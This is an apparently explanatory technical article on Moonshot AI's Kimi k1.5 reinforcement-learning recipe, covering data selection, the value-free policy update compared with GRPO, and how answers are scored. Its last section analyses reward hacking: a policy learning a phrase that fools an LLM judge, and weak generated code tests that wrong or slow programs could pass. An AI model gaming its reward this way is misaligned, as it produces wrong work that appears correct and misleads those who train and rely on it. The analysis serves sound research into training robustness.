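# The Kimi k1.5 reinforcement learning recipe for long chain-of-thought reasoning

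## What is Kimi k1.5, and why was it trained without a value function or tree search?

Kimi k1.5 is a large language model that accepts text and images and writes out a long stretch of reasoning before it answers. Its maker, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, described the training method in a technical report, the Kimi Team's *Kimi k1.5* (2025). The report appeared in January 2025 and reached its fourth version that June. Another Chinese company, DeepSeek-AI, also published a report on a rival model that January, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). OpenAI had released its o1 reasoning model in 2024 without explaining the training in detail, so the two reports were among the first detailed accounts of how to build such a model.

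Both companies relied on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, guided by a score. The Kimi Team's reason was that pretraining helps only while there is more good human text to train on, whereas a model that learns from its own scored attempts is not limited to a fixed stock of data. The team also emphasized that it did not use value functions, Monte Carlo tree search or process reward models.

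### Terms

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far, then samples one. The product of the sampled tokens' probabilities is the probability of the whole response, so one can treat the model as a policy $\pi_\theta$, a distribution over responses to a prompt, where $\theta$ is the model's trainable parameters. The reasoning a model writes before its final answer is its chain of thought (CoT). A "long CoT" runs to thousands or tens of thousands of tokens.

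In reinforcement learning the policy writes a response, also called a rollout, and a scoring procedure gives it a number, the reward. Training then makes high-reward responses more probable. With $x$ for the problem, $z$ for the chain of thought, $y$ for the final answer and $y^*$ for the reference answer, the goal for k1.5 was

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)\sim D,\;(y,z)\sim \pi_\theta}\left[\,r(x,y,y^*)\,\right]$$

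where $D$ is the collection of training problems and the reward $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The chain of thought $z$ does not appear in the reward. It counts only through the answer it leads to.

A single reward for a 20,000-token response gives little information about which steps helped, so researchers have tried to provide more detailed feedback. A value function estimates the reward to expect from an unfinished response if the policy continues it. The change in that estimate across a step is the step's advantage, which measures whether the step helped. In practice the value function is a second network, also called a value model or critic, and is often as large as the policy. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), for years the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, trains one alongside the policy. A process reward model directly judges each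 intermediate step as good or bad. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of partial solutions. It repeatedly picks a promising branch, extends it, estimates how good the result is, and passes the estimate back up the tree to guide the next pick. The Go programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero made this method famous.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a policy $\pi$ has moved from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from $\pi$, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. Training often subtracts a multiple of it from the reward to keep the policy close to the reference. Data is on-policy when the responses come from the policy being updated, and off-policy when they come from an older one. The k1.5 update rule allows off-policy data. Like DeepSeek's GRPO algorithm, it compares each reward with the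 average for the same prompt, which serves the purpose of a value function with very little computation.

### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

Moonshot trained k1.5 in four stages. Pretraining began with text alone (English, Chinese, code, mathematics and general knowledge), then added images until vision-text data made up 30 per cent of the mix. A "cooldown" on cleaner and partly synthetic data followed. The team then extended the context window, the amount of text the model can consider at once, from 4,096 tokens to 32,768 and then 131,072.

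Next came ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers, on about a million text examples and another million with images. The third stage was light fine-tuning on long chains of thought. The team obtained these by prompting and kept reasoning paths that it had verified. It calls the set small but doesn't give a number. The examples show a model planning, checking its intermediate steps, reconsidering and trying alternatives, so k1.5 did not have to discover backtracking from rewards alone. DeepSeek's R1-Zero was a purer test of learning from rewards, because it went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-AI reports that R1-Zero's responses still grew longer and came to include verification and reflection, and that its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per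 cent. For R1 itself, DeepSeek also began with thousands of long chain-of-thought examples, mainly to make the output readable.

Reinforcement learning was the fourth stage, and it depends heavily on which problems the model practises. To grade their difficulty, the team had the fine-tuned model answer each problem ten times at a fairly high temperature, which makes the answers more varied. The share of correct answers is the pass rate, so a problem with two right answers in ten scores 0.2. The pass rate measures difficulty for this model rather than for a human student, and it let the team discard most of the trivial problems before training. A separate filter removed problems whose answers were easy to guess.

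Two rules then determined how training problems were chosen. Curriculum sampling starts with easier problems and moves to harder ones. Prioritised sampling tracks the model's success rate $s_i$ on each problem $i$ and draws problems in proportion to $1-s_i$, so a problem with a 20 per cent success rate comes up eight times as often as one with 90 per cent. Used alone, prioritised sampling most favours problems that the model never solves. Every response to those problems earns zero, so none scores above the average and the correctness reward provides no signal for the update. Starting with easier problems limits this waste early on. The Kimi Team gives a similar reason for the curriculum: a weak model produces few correct samples on hard problems for the computation used.

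The team tested only the curriculum. One run drew uniformly from a mix of easy and hard problems throughout. The other did the same until iteration 24, then switched to only hard problems and ended with clearly higher accuracy. This supports spending more of the later training on hard problems. It is weaker evidence that the order of problems matters, because no run used only hard problems from the start and the first phase used the full mix rather than an easy set.

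### Searching inside one response

Tree search looks like a natural fit for hard problems, since people also try an approach, see it fail and go back. The Kimi Team reaches its alternative by redescribing what a search algorithm does. Let $s$ be a partial solution, meaning the problem plus the thoughts so far, and let $v(s)$ be a critic's feedback on it. At step $t$ the algorithm has a history

$$s_1, v(s_1), \dots, s_{t-1}, v(s_{t-1})$$

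from which it picks the next partial solution to explore, and it then produces feedback on that one. But thoughts are text, and feedback can be text as well ("this fails, because the sum has to be even"). The history is therefore one long string, and the search algorithm is a rule for continuing it. A language model is also a rule for continuing strings. Instead of building a tree around the model, one can train the model to write out the search, dead ends included, within a single response. The number of tokens takes the place of the search budget, and a longer context window permits a longer search.

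Searching within a single chain of thought makes deployment simpler, because there are no parallel branches to run and coordinate. The model also has all its earlier failed attempts as context, whereas a node in a search tree holds only the path that leads to it.

The idea already had some experimental support. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a small model from scratch on transcripts of heuristic solvers' searches, including their mistakes. Its search accuracy was 25 per cent higher than that of models trained only on the optimal path. After further fine-tuning, the SoS models solved 36 per cent of previously unsolved problems, including some that none of the heuristic solvers could solve. The main obstacle was length. Exhaustive searches overrun a fixed context window, as *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training*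 (2024) points out, so the transcripts had to come from shorter, heuristic searches that performed worse. Moonshot's 128,000-token window for reinforcement learning relaxes that limit considerably.

The flattening argument shows that a response *can* contain a search, but only experiments can show whether rewarding correct answers teaches a model to search well. The Kimi Team itself introduces the idea with "if feasible". A single response also lacks the separate evaluator that a tree search can use, and its attempts can influence one another, whereas the branches of a tree can be kept independent.

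Moonshot published no run with tree search for comparison. The nearest thing to a test is in *DeepSeek-R1*, which lists tree search among its failed attempts. DeepSeek had its model mark off reasoning steps with tags, searched over those steps with the help of a pretrained value model, trained both the policy and the value model on the answers that the search found, and repeated the cycle. The space of possible token sequences is vastly larger than that of chess moves, and when the researchers capped how far each node could expand, the search tended to get stuck in local optima. The search also depended at every step on the value model, and they could not train one fine-grained enough for repeated cycles to keep improving the results, although search with a fixed value model did help at test time.

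DeepSeek had no more success with process reward models. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and their correctness is hard to judge because automatic labels were unreliable and human labels do not scale. A learned reward model for steps also invites reward hacking, where the policy produces text that scores well without solving the problem. DeepSeek still found such models useful for ranking finished responses, but not useful enough to justify their overhead in large-scale training.

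This is an account from engineers, without published scores, and DeepSeek-AI warns against concluding that the methods cannot work. Still, it is consistent with Moonshot's choice and describes specific ways the methods failed. There is also evidence that separate attempts can reach correct answers that searching within one long response misses. When DeepSeek sampled many responses from R1 and took the most common answer, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 79.8 to 86.7 per cent.

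### The case against a value function

Moonshot trained Kimi k1.5 without a value function for two reasons. One was efficiency. The other was the Kimi Team's hypothesis that a value function would discourage the trial and error that long reasoning needs. Suppose the model has written part of a chain of thought and could continue with a sound step or a faulty one. A perfect value function would rate the faulty step lower, and training would discourage it. But the model might take the faulty step, notice the error and still reach the right answer, which is useful trial and error. If the reward depends only on the final answer, that whole response is rewarded.

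Some invented numbers help to test this. Say the model is equally likely to take either step, and that it goes on to succeed 90 per cent of the time after the sound step and 30 per cent after the faulty one. Its average success is 60 per cent. A perfect value function then gives the faulty step an advantage of 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3. Without one, training compares the final reward with the average of 0.6. A response that recovers from the faulty step gets +0.4 on every token, the faulty ones included, and a response that fails gets −0.6. Recovery happens in 30 per cent of cases, so the faulty step receives on average

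$$0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times (-0.6) = -0.3$$

which is exactly what the value function gave it. This is no accident of the numbers. Subtracting a baseline leaves the average policy gradient unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the sampled response, a condition that *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) spells out, and the same reasoning covers a baseline that depends only on the text before the step in question. An accurate value function would moreover credit the recovery itself, since the steps that repair the error lift the expected reward from 0.3 to 1.

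So the hypothesis does not hold for on-policy averages. It might hold in small batches, where some recovered errors persist longer by chance, but Moonshot reported no experiment on that. The actual effect of a value function is to reduce noise when its estimates are good and add bias when they are bad. The practical case against using one is therefore stronger than the conceptual case. DeepSeek-AI's practical objections are that a value model takes about as much memory as the policy and that, in a long chain of thought, it must predict the outcome from text that the policy may later retract.

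In DeepSeek's comparison on a 16-billion-parameter model and the MATH problem set, PPO's performance depended heavily on $\lambda$, the setting that controls how it mixes the value model's estimates with the actual reward. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at the common default of 0.95 but nearly caught up at 1.0. It did worse at 0.95 because the weight of the final reward shrinks by 5 per cent with each token back from the end. A hundred tokens back, the weight is $0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$, so the training signal for earlier tokens comes almost entirely from the value model's estimates.

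Three months after the k1.5 report, Yue, Yuan, Yu and colleagues at ByteDance argued in *VAPO* (2025) that using a properly trained value model is better than using none. They started from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, used no supervised fine-tuning, and measured average accuracy on AIME 2024 over 32 attempts. Plain PPO reached 5 per cent. The published results without a value model were 47 per cent for DeepSeek's R1-Zero recipe on the same base and 50 per cent for DAPO, a refinement of GRPO. VAPO reached 60 per cent by making seven changes to PPO. Three concern the value model: pretraining it on responses from a fixed policy before the policy starts to learn, using $\lambda = 1$ for its training targets, and adapting the policy's $\lambda$ to response length. Removing these three changes one at a time lowered the score to 11, 33 and 45 per cent, respectively.

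A badly initialised value model is a more likely cause of plain PPO's collapse than the principle of crediting individual steps. Under plain PPO, responses shrank drastically and the model began to answer without reasoning, which looks like what the Kimi Team feared from value functions. But VAPO also has a value model, and its responses grew longer than DAPO's. It is unclear how much of VAPO's ten-point lead over DAPO comes from the value model, because Yue and colleagues did not run their full recipe with a group average in its place. One of their changes, an extra imitation loss on correct responses, has nothing to do with value estimates, and the score was 54 without it.

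Later work also suggests that value models can be made to work in long-CoT training. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) attributes their instability to the update recipe and finds that it lessens when each policy update is small and low in variance. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) has the value model reason in words before it gives an estimate, and *Le Critique* (2026) gives the value model information the policy doesn't have, such as a reference solution. Even so, omitting the value model has remained a workable simplification. *S3AC* (2026) describes the practice as still widely used and cites Moonshot's 2026 reports among its examples, though it notes that when the final answer is wrong, useful steps receive the same negative signal as the steps that caused the error.

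### Scores and weights

The two January models scored similarly on the benchmarks of early 2025. MATH-500 consists of 500 mathematics problems, Codeforces and LiveCodeBench test competitive programming, and MathVista tests mathematical reasoning about images.

| Benchmark | Kimi k1.5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 77.5 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (%) | 96.2 | 97.3 |
| Codeforces (percentile) | 94 | 96.3 |
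| LiveCodeBench (%) | 62.5 | 65.9 |
| MathVista (%) | 74.9 | none (text-only model) |

R1's small lead does not show that GRPO is better than Moonshot's update rule, because the models differed in other ways. DeepSeek built R1 on a base model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active per token, while Moonshot did not disclose the size of its base model. The training problems and the rest of the fine-tuning also differed. The tests were not quite the same either. The LiveCodeBench questions date from December 2024 to February 2025 for k1.5 and from August 2024 to January 2025 for R1, and the Kimi Team obtained its Codeforces figure by majority voting over several programs, using test cases that k1.5 had written. On AIME 2024, the gap is less than one of the 30 problems.

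Outsiders cannot settle the question by experimenting on the models, because Moonshot never released the k1.5 weights, whereas DeepSeek published those of both R1 and R1-Zero. Moonshot did later release the weights of its 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November 2026 (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). At its launch that October, the model ranked second to Claude Opus 5.5 on the Artificial Analysis index (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026).

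## How does the policy update work, and how does it differ from DeepSeek-R1's GRPO?

Kimi k1.5 has no value function, so it learns from a single reward for each response. The update rule determines how much that reward changes the probability of the whole response. The Kimi Team took this rule from policy mirror descent, an older family of reinforcement learning methods. At each iteration, the team saves a copy of the current model as the reference policy, samples responses from that copy, and trains the model on them. The trained model becomes the reference policy for the next iteration.

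### From the objective to the gradient

At iteration $i$ the aim is a high reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\theta_i}$:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)\sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{(y,z)\sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y,y^*)] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(x)\,\|\,\pi_{\theta_i}(x)\big)\Big]$$

The number $\tau>0$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy could be any distribution at all, this problem would have an exact solution:

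$$\pi^*(y,z\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\theta_i}(y,z\mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y,y^*)/\tau)}{Z}$$

Each response keeps its old probability, multiplied by $\exp(r/\tau)$, and the normaliser $Z$ rescales everything so that the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute $Z$ for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible text. Nor can anyone set the probabilities one by one. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives an equation that the ideal policy satisfies for each response separately:

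$$r(x,y,y^*)-\tau\log Z=\tau\log\frac{\pi^*(y,z\mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_i}(y,z\mid x)}$$

The equation holds whichever policy wrote the response, so the method can use off-policy data. It also turns the problem into a regression: adjust $\theta$ until the two sides agree on the sampled responses. The loss is the squared difference,

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(r-\tau\log Z-\tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y,z\mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_i}(y,z\mid x)}\right)^2\right]$$

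with responses drawn from $\pi_{\theta_i}$. One could estimate $\tau\log Z$ from $k$ sampled responses as $\tau\log\frac1k\sum_j\exp(r_j/\tau)$. According to *Kimi k1.5*, the plain average reward $\bar r$ also works well, and the team justifies it by a limit: as $\tau$ grows, $\tau\log Z$ approaches the expected reward. Putting $\bar r$ into the loss, differentiating, and multiplying by $-1/(2\tau)$ gives the direction of the update for one problem:

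$$\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^k\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_j,z_j\mid x)\,(r_j-\bar r)-\frac{\tau}{2}\nabla_\theta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j,z_j\mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_i}(y_j,z_j\mid x)}\right)^2\right]$$

The first term is an ordinary policy gradient with a mean baseline, which raises the probability of responses that scored above average and lowers that of the rest. The second term pulls the policy back towards the reference. Together, they weight the gradient of each response's log-probability by $r_j-\bar r-\tau\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\theta_i})$. This weight shrinks to zero as the log-ratio approaches $(r_j-\bar r)/\tau$ and changes sign beyond it. At the start of an iteration, the policy is identical to the reference and the penalty has no gradient, so the penalty affects updates only from the second step onwards.

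The team also resets the optimiser at the start of each iteration, because the new reference policy changes the optimisation problem. Without a reset, the optimiser would typically carry over running averages of gradients from the previous problem.

### Four responses, one correct

Suppose the model answers a problem four times and gets it right once. The mean reward is 0.25, so the correct response has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The estimate of $\tau\log Z$ from the same four rewards is $\tau\log\frac{e^{1/\tau}+3}{4}$, which depends on $\tau$:

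| $\tau$ | $\tau\log Z$ | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.25 |

The mean is a good substitute for the true normaliser at $\tau=10$ but a poor one at $\tau=0.1$, where the normaliser would give the correct response only +0.14 and each wrong response −0.86.

The Kimi Team compared its rule with ReST, which repeatedly fine-tunes the model on its best responses and never lowers the probability of wrong ones. In the example, ReST would train on the one correct response and ignore the other three. The k1.5 rule needed fewer samples to learn, and *Kimi k1.5* attributes this to the negative gradients that negative advantages produce. The experiment isn't evidence that the rule is better than GRPO, which also has negative gradients.

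### GRPO side by side

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in its DeepSeekMath paper of 2024 and later used it for R1. For $K$ responses $y_1,\dots,y_K$ to one prompt, counting the chain of thought as part of each response, GRPO maximises

$$\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K\frac1{|y_i|}\sum_{j=1}^{|y_i|}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,j}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,j},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A_i\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}_{i,j}\Big],\qquad A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

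Here $\rho_{i,j}$ is the probability of token $j$ under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. $\mathrm{KL}_{i,j}$ estimates the divergence from a reference policy at that token, and $\beta$ sets its weight.

Both methods subtract the group's mean reward, but GRPO then divides by the standard deviation. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.433, so the advantages become +1.73 and −0.58. The division matters more when success is rarer. With one correct response in sixteen, that response's advantage is 0.94 in k1.5 and 3.87 in GRPO. GRPO puts all problems with mixed results on the same scale, whereas k1.5 gives less total weight to problems the model almost always or almost never solves.

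The two methods also limit policy changes differently. In GRPO with $\epsilon=0.2$, a token in a good response stops contributing to the gradient once it has become 20 per cent more likely. The k1.5 penalty grows smoothly with the size of the log-ratio of the entire response and has no cut-off. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1 per cent more likely, no token comes near GRPO's limit, but the whole response becomes about 21,000 times more likely. The k1.5 penalty applies to that total change, a log-ratio of almost 10.

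GRPO uses two older policies, one that sampled the responses and one that anchors the KL penalty. k1.5 uses a single policy for both purposes, and the team replaces it at every iteration. DeepSeek also replaced its reference policy, but only periodically. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) connects this periodic replacement to mirror descent. GRPO also divides each response's contribution by its length, while k1.5 does not, and this difference affects how long responses become.

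### What the mean baseline really optimises

The mean is a poor estimate of $\tau\log Z$ when $\tau$ is small, so the k1.5 loss no longer solves the problem the team derived it from. In *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) worked out the problem it solves instead.

The example shows where the difference comes from. Let the four responses stand for the whole distribution and set $\tau=1$. With the exact normaliser, the regression targets are to multiply the probability of the correct response by 1.90 and that of each wrong one by 0.70. The new probabilities then sum to one. With the mean baseline the factors are 2.12 and 0.78, and the sum is 1.11. No policy can match those targets, so the best fit is a compromise. Xu and colleagues prove that the compromise is the policy that maximises

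$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)-\frac{\lambda}{2\tau}\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t),\qquad \chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}\Big[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_t}-1\Big)^2\Big]$$

where $\pi_t$ is the reference policy and $\lambda$ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The mean baseline therefore adds a second penalty, the chi-squared divergence, which punishes large changes in probability much harder than KL does.

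For rewards of 0 and 1 and a success rate $p$, the weight $\lambda/(2\tau)$ tends to $p(1-p)/2$ as $\tau$ shrinks, so the extra penalty remains even when the KL penalty has almost vanished. Its weight is largest at $p=0.5$, but its effect is strongest when success is rare. To make every response correct, the policy must multiply the probability of correct responses by $1/p$, which gives a chi-squared divergence of $(1-p)/p$. At the limiting weight, the penalty for this change is $(1-p)^2/2$, while the expected reward rises by $1-p$. The penalty is nearly half the gain when $p$ is close to zero and a negligible fraction of it when $p$ is close to one.

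By the equations, with $\tau=0.1$, the ideal KL-only update would raise a success rate of 25 per cent to 99.99 per cent, and the mean-baseline update would raise it to about 95 per cent. From 1 per cent, the KL-only update would reach 99.6 per cent, but the mean-baseline update would reach only about 26 per cent.

Slower progress on hard problems may not be a drawback in practice, because these figures assume unlimited samples. With sixteen responses and a 1 per cent success rate, most groups contain no correct answer, and the estimate of $\tau\log Z$ is then 0. If one response is correct, the estimate jumps to 0.72, and the target cuts the probability of every wrong response roughly 1,400-fold. The mean rises from 0 to 0.06, and the corresponding cut is less than twofold. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, training with the estimated normaliser was highly unstable and could collapse even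 at a much larger $\tau$, while training with the mean stayed stable.

The experiments used two open Qwen models, trained on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested on the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests with 32 attempts per problem. Each batch held 512 prompts with 16 responses each and was split into 16 successive updates, so every update after the first used responses from an older version of the model. An on-policy run generated new responses for every update. The comparison also included GSPO, a variant of GRPO that clips one length-adjusted ratio per response.

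| Method | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Qwen3-30B-A3B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 13.80 | 32.24 |
| GSPO | 13.75 | 43.96 |
| On-policy gradient | 18.49 | not run |
| Mean baseline, $\tau=0.005$ | 19.58 | not run |
| Mean baseline, $\tau=0.01$ | 17.55 | 42.55 |
| Mean baseline, $\tau=0.02$ | 19.58 | not run |
| Mean baseline, $\tau=0.1$ | not run | 44.01 |

The k1.5-style rule beats GRPO by a wide margin on both models, but GRPO was trained on stale data, where it is known to struggle. The on-policy run uses a plain policy gradient with a group baseline, and Xu and colleagues found that GRPO's advantage estimates gave similar results in that setting. Staleness therefore probably explains most of GRPO's deficit on the smaller model. The k1.5-style rule is at best one point ahead of on-policy training, and this lead could easily be noise because the rule's score changes by two points between neighbouring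 values of $\tau$, with no clear trend. On the larger model, the rule only ties with GSPO.

The rule does offer speed. Large batches make generation much more efficient, and the time per token fell from 0.0569 to 0.0126 milliseconds, which Xu and colleagues report as a 4.6-fold speedup over on-policy training. Nearly all of the saving came from generation. The reason to use the rule is therefore that it tolerates stale data, and I don't take the table as evidence that it learns more from fresh data than GRPO does.

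Their implementation also differs from Moonshot's. It divides the loss by response length, uses rewards of +1 and −1, and leaves each response's reward out of its own baseline.

### Why the reference policy moves

Huang and colleagues argue that resetting the reference at every iteration keeps the model able to produce correct answers in a reasonable number of attempts. They measure this by the model's coverage, the average over prompts of $1/\pi(\text{best responses})$, which is the average number of attempts the model needs to produce a best response. Lower coverage is better, and a model that succeeds one time in four on every problem has a coverage of 4.

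Coverage can get worse while the average reward improves. A common, fairly good response can gain probability faster than a less common but better one, which then becomes even rarer. Huang and colleagues construct a case with a single prompt in which the base model needs at most six attempts. Under REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method that PPO and GRPO build on, the number of attempts needed then grows exponentially in $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed shortfall from the best reward. Training stalls because the best response hardly ever appears. The gradients in this example are exact, so sampling noise does not cause the stall.

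A KL penalty towards the base model does not help, because a strong penalty limits improvement and one weak enough to allow a near-optimal policy also allows the collapse. Moving the reference avoids this problem because each step can stay small while the changes add up. After $t$ exact steps the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}\,e^{t r/\tau}$, so the best responses become more likely relative to all others at every step. With 0/1 rewards, a starting success rate of 25 per cent and $\tau=1$, the success rate reaches 87 per cent after three steps and 98 per cent after five. One step at $\tau=0.2$ would have the same target as those five steps but would be much harder to carry out from a limited sample.

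In practice, updates are only approximate. Huang and colleagues show that if each update is close enough to its exact target, then on most prompts every policy during training produces a best response at least half as often as the base model. For a k1.5-style update with the mean baseline, they prove that the number of samples and gradient steps needed grows polynomially, roughly as $C^{5/4}/\varepsilon^{7/2}$, where $C$ is the base model's coverage, compared with $C/\varepsilon^3$ for an unclipped form of PPO with resets. The mean baseline needs more samples and gradient steps because it biases each step towards the reference, and keeping that bias small requires a larger $\tau$ and therefore more iterations. However, it also makes the loss convex in their setting, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local optimum.

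That setting is much simpler than a real language model. The policy adjusts weights on fixed features, the reward is linear in the same features, and each response counts as a single unit regardless of length. The proof also requires a large $\tau$ and an accurate solution at every iteration, so the guarantee does not cover runs like those of Xu and colleagues, which used $\tau$ values of 0.1 and below with 16 updates per batch.

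The collapse example also doesn't apply to k1.5's correctness reward on a single problem, because that reward is either 0 or 1. The average reward is then the success rate, so one cannot rise while the other falls. Collapse in k1.5 would need another cause, such as graded rewards from the length penalty, or updates that improve performance on one problem but harm it on another through shared parameters.

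Resetting the reference policy doesn't favour Moonshot's rule over DeepSeek's either. Huang and colleagues prove similar guarantees for simplified versions of PPO and GRPO with a KL penalty and a moving reference, which they note resemble DeepSeek's training. In their analysis, clipping limits the number of samples needed when probability ratios become large, while the KL penalty makes each step easy to optimise.

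### The objective in later Kimi models

Moonshot used the same objective, with its squared loss and mean baseline, for Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters (*Kimi K2 Technical Report*, 2025). The team minimised it with Muon, the optimiser family it had also used in pretraining. It also made three additions to address problems of training on many kinds of task at once. It added an imitation loss on hand-picked examples to guard against forgetting, started with a high sampling temperature and then lowered it to encourage early exploration, and set a token budget for each type of task.

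The first substantial change to the update came with *Kimi K2.5* (2026). Writing $\rho_{i,j}$ for the token ratio as before and $N$ for the total number of generated tokens, the objective for one problem is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^K\sum_{j=1}^{|y_i|}\Big[\mathrm{Clip}(\rho_{i,j},\alpha,\beta)\,(r_i-\bar r)-\tau\,(\log\rho_{i,j})^2\Big]$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are now the clipping limits. A token whose log-ratio falls outside the permitted range contributes no policy gradient. PPO and GRPO apply their limits only in the direction that the advantage favours: if a token in a good response has become much less likely, they still push it back up. K2.5's rule drops the token whatever the sign of the advantage.

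Moonshot used the clipping because one system generates the responses and another trains the model, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. This mismatch makes the data more off-policy. The team found the clipping essential for stable training on long tasks with many rounds of tool use.

The formula also now applies the penalty to each token separately, a change that *Kimi K2.5* does not discuss. If 1,000 tokens each drift by 0.01 in the same direction, the k1.5 penalty squares the total and gets 100, while the K2.5 penalty adds up the squares and gets 0.1, before any averaging. K2.5 therefore penalizes a slow drift across a long response far less. Token-level ratios and clipping make K2.5's objective closer to GRPO than k1.5's was, but it still doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and it averages over all tokens instead of within each response.

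The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for the 2.8-trillion-parameter model on general, agentic and coding tasks at several levels of reasoning effort, but doesn't specify the policy update. Diogenes / Oratis's study notes on the July 2026 report, also titled *Kimi K3*, list nine separately trained experts, one for each combination of domain and effort level. Moonshot then distilled them into one model, which learned from the experts on responses it had generated itself. Neither source makes clear whether the experts were still trained with the K2.5 objective.

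## How are answers scored, and how can the scoring be cheated?

The k1.5 update reinforces any response with an above-average reward, even when the scoring is wrong. Apart from a length penalty, the reward is 0 or 1 and depends only on the final answer, so a faulty argument that reaches the right number gets the same reward as a sound one.

Fixed rules can score some answers, such as programs, which either pass their tests or fail. Mathematical answers are harder to score because different expressions can mean the same thing. If the reference answer is $a^2-4$ and the model writes $(a+2)(a-2)$, the model is right, but a program that compares the two strings would give it 0. Algebra software could expand the brackets, but many answers also contain words, units or unusual notation. Moonshot instead trained a language model to judge whether an answer matches the reference.

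### Two judges for mathematics

The team built two reward models, and both take the question, the reference answer and the response as input. The "classic" one follows InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 method for training models on human preferences. Its extra output layer produces a single number that indicates whether the response is correct. The team fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples. The other, the chain-of-thought reward model, is a Kimi model fine-tuned on a similar number of examples with written reasoning. It compares the answers step by step, then outputs its result in JSON, a text format that software can read.

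*Kimi k1.5* reports that, in manual spot checks, the classic reward model was about 84.4 per cent accurate and the chain-of-thought reward model 98.5 per cent. The team used the chain-of-thought model for training but published no comparison of training runs to show how much its higher accuracy improved the policy.

How much harm a 1.5 per cent error rate does depends on how often the policy is right. Suppose the policy solves a hard problem once in 100 attempts, and the judge errs equally often on right and wrong answers. Out of 1,000 responses, about 10 are correct, and the judge accepts nearly all of them. It also accepts about 15 of the 990 wrong ones, so most of the rewarded responses are wrong. A judge with the classic model's error rate would accept about 8 correct responses and 154 wrong ones.

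The Kimi Team gives neither the size of the spot checks nor the split between wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers. If the team checked 200 verdicts, a score of 98.5 means 197 were right, and the true accuracy could plausibly be between about 96 and 99.5 per cent. A larger sample would narrow that range, but it would still measure accuracy only on the kinds of response sampled, and training changes the kinds of response the policy writes.

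Suppose some odd phrase always makes the judge accept a wrong answer, and the policy initially writes it in one response in 100,000. A manual check of a few thousand responses would probably miss it. On a problem the policy cannot solve, only responses containing the phrase earn a reward. Under the exact KL-penalised update with $\tau=1$, each iteration multiplies the odds of the phrase by $e\approx2.7$, so after twelve iterations it would appear in more than half of the responses. Real training can reinforce the phrase only after sampling it, but a long run samples far more responses than anyone checks by hand.

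### Generated tests for code

Many programming problems on the web come without test cases, so Moonshot had k1.5 help create them. The team focused on problems that need no special judge, a custom checking program for cases where more than one output is acceptable. It gave the model the problem statement and the usage instructions for CYaRon, a library for generating test data. The resulting generator produced 50 test cases per problem.

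The team then ran ten known solutions on each test case and kept the case if at least seven gave matching results. They kept the problem if at least nine of the ten solutions passed every remaining case. Agreement is a sensible check because an invalid input tends to make correct programs crash or disagree. The check also tolerates an occasional faulty program among the ten.

Of 1,000 sampled contest problems, about 614 needed no special judge. For these, the team obtained 463 generators that each produced at least 40 valid test cases, and 323 problems passed the final check.

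Both agreement rules test whether correct programs pass, but not whether wrong programs fail. Fifty very small inputs would satisfy both rules, since all the correct solutions would agree on them. A program that is too slow on large inputs would also pass those tests and earn the full reward. Running known wrong submissions against the tests would have measured this weakness, but *Kimi k1.5* describes no such step.

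### Right answers for the wrong reasons

*Kimi k1.5* deals with reward hacking mainly by filtering out vulnerable questions in advance, and it reports no case of the policy learning to cheat. The team noticed that some difficult problems have answers that are easy to guess, so a model can be right despite bad reasoning. They therefore excluded multiple-choice and true/false questions. They also excluded proof questions, which usually state the conclusion already, so checking the final answer shows little.

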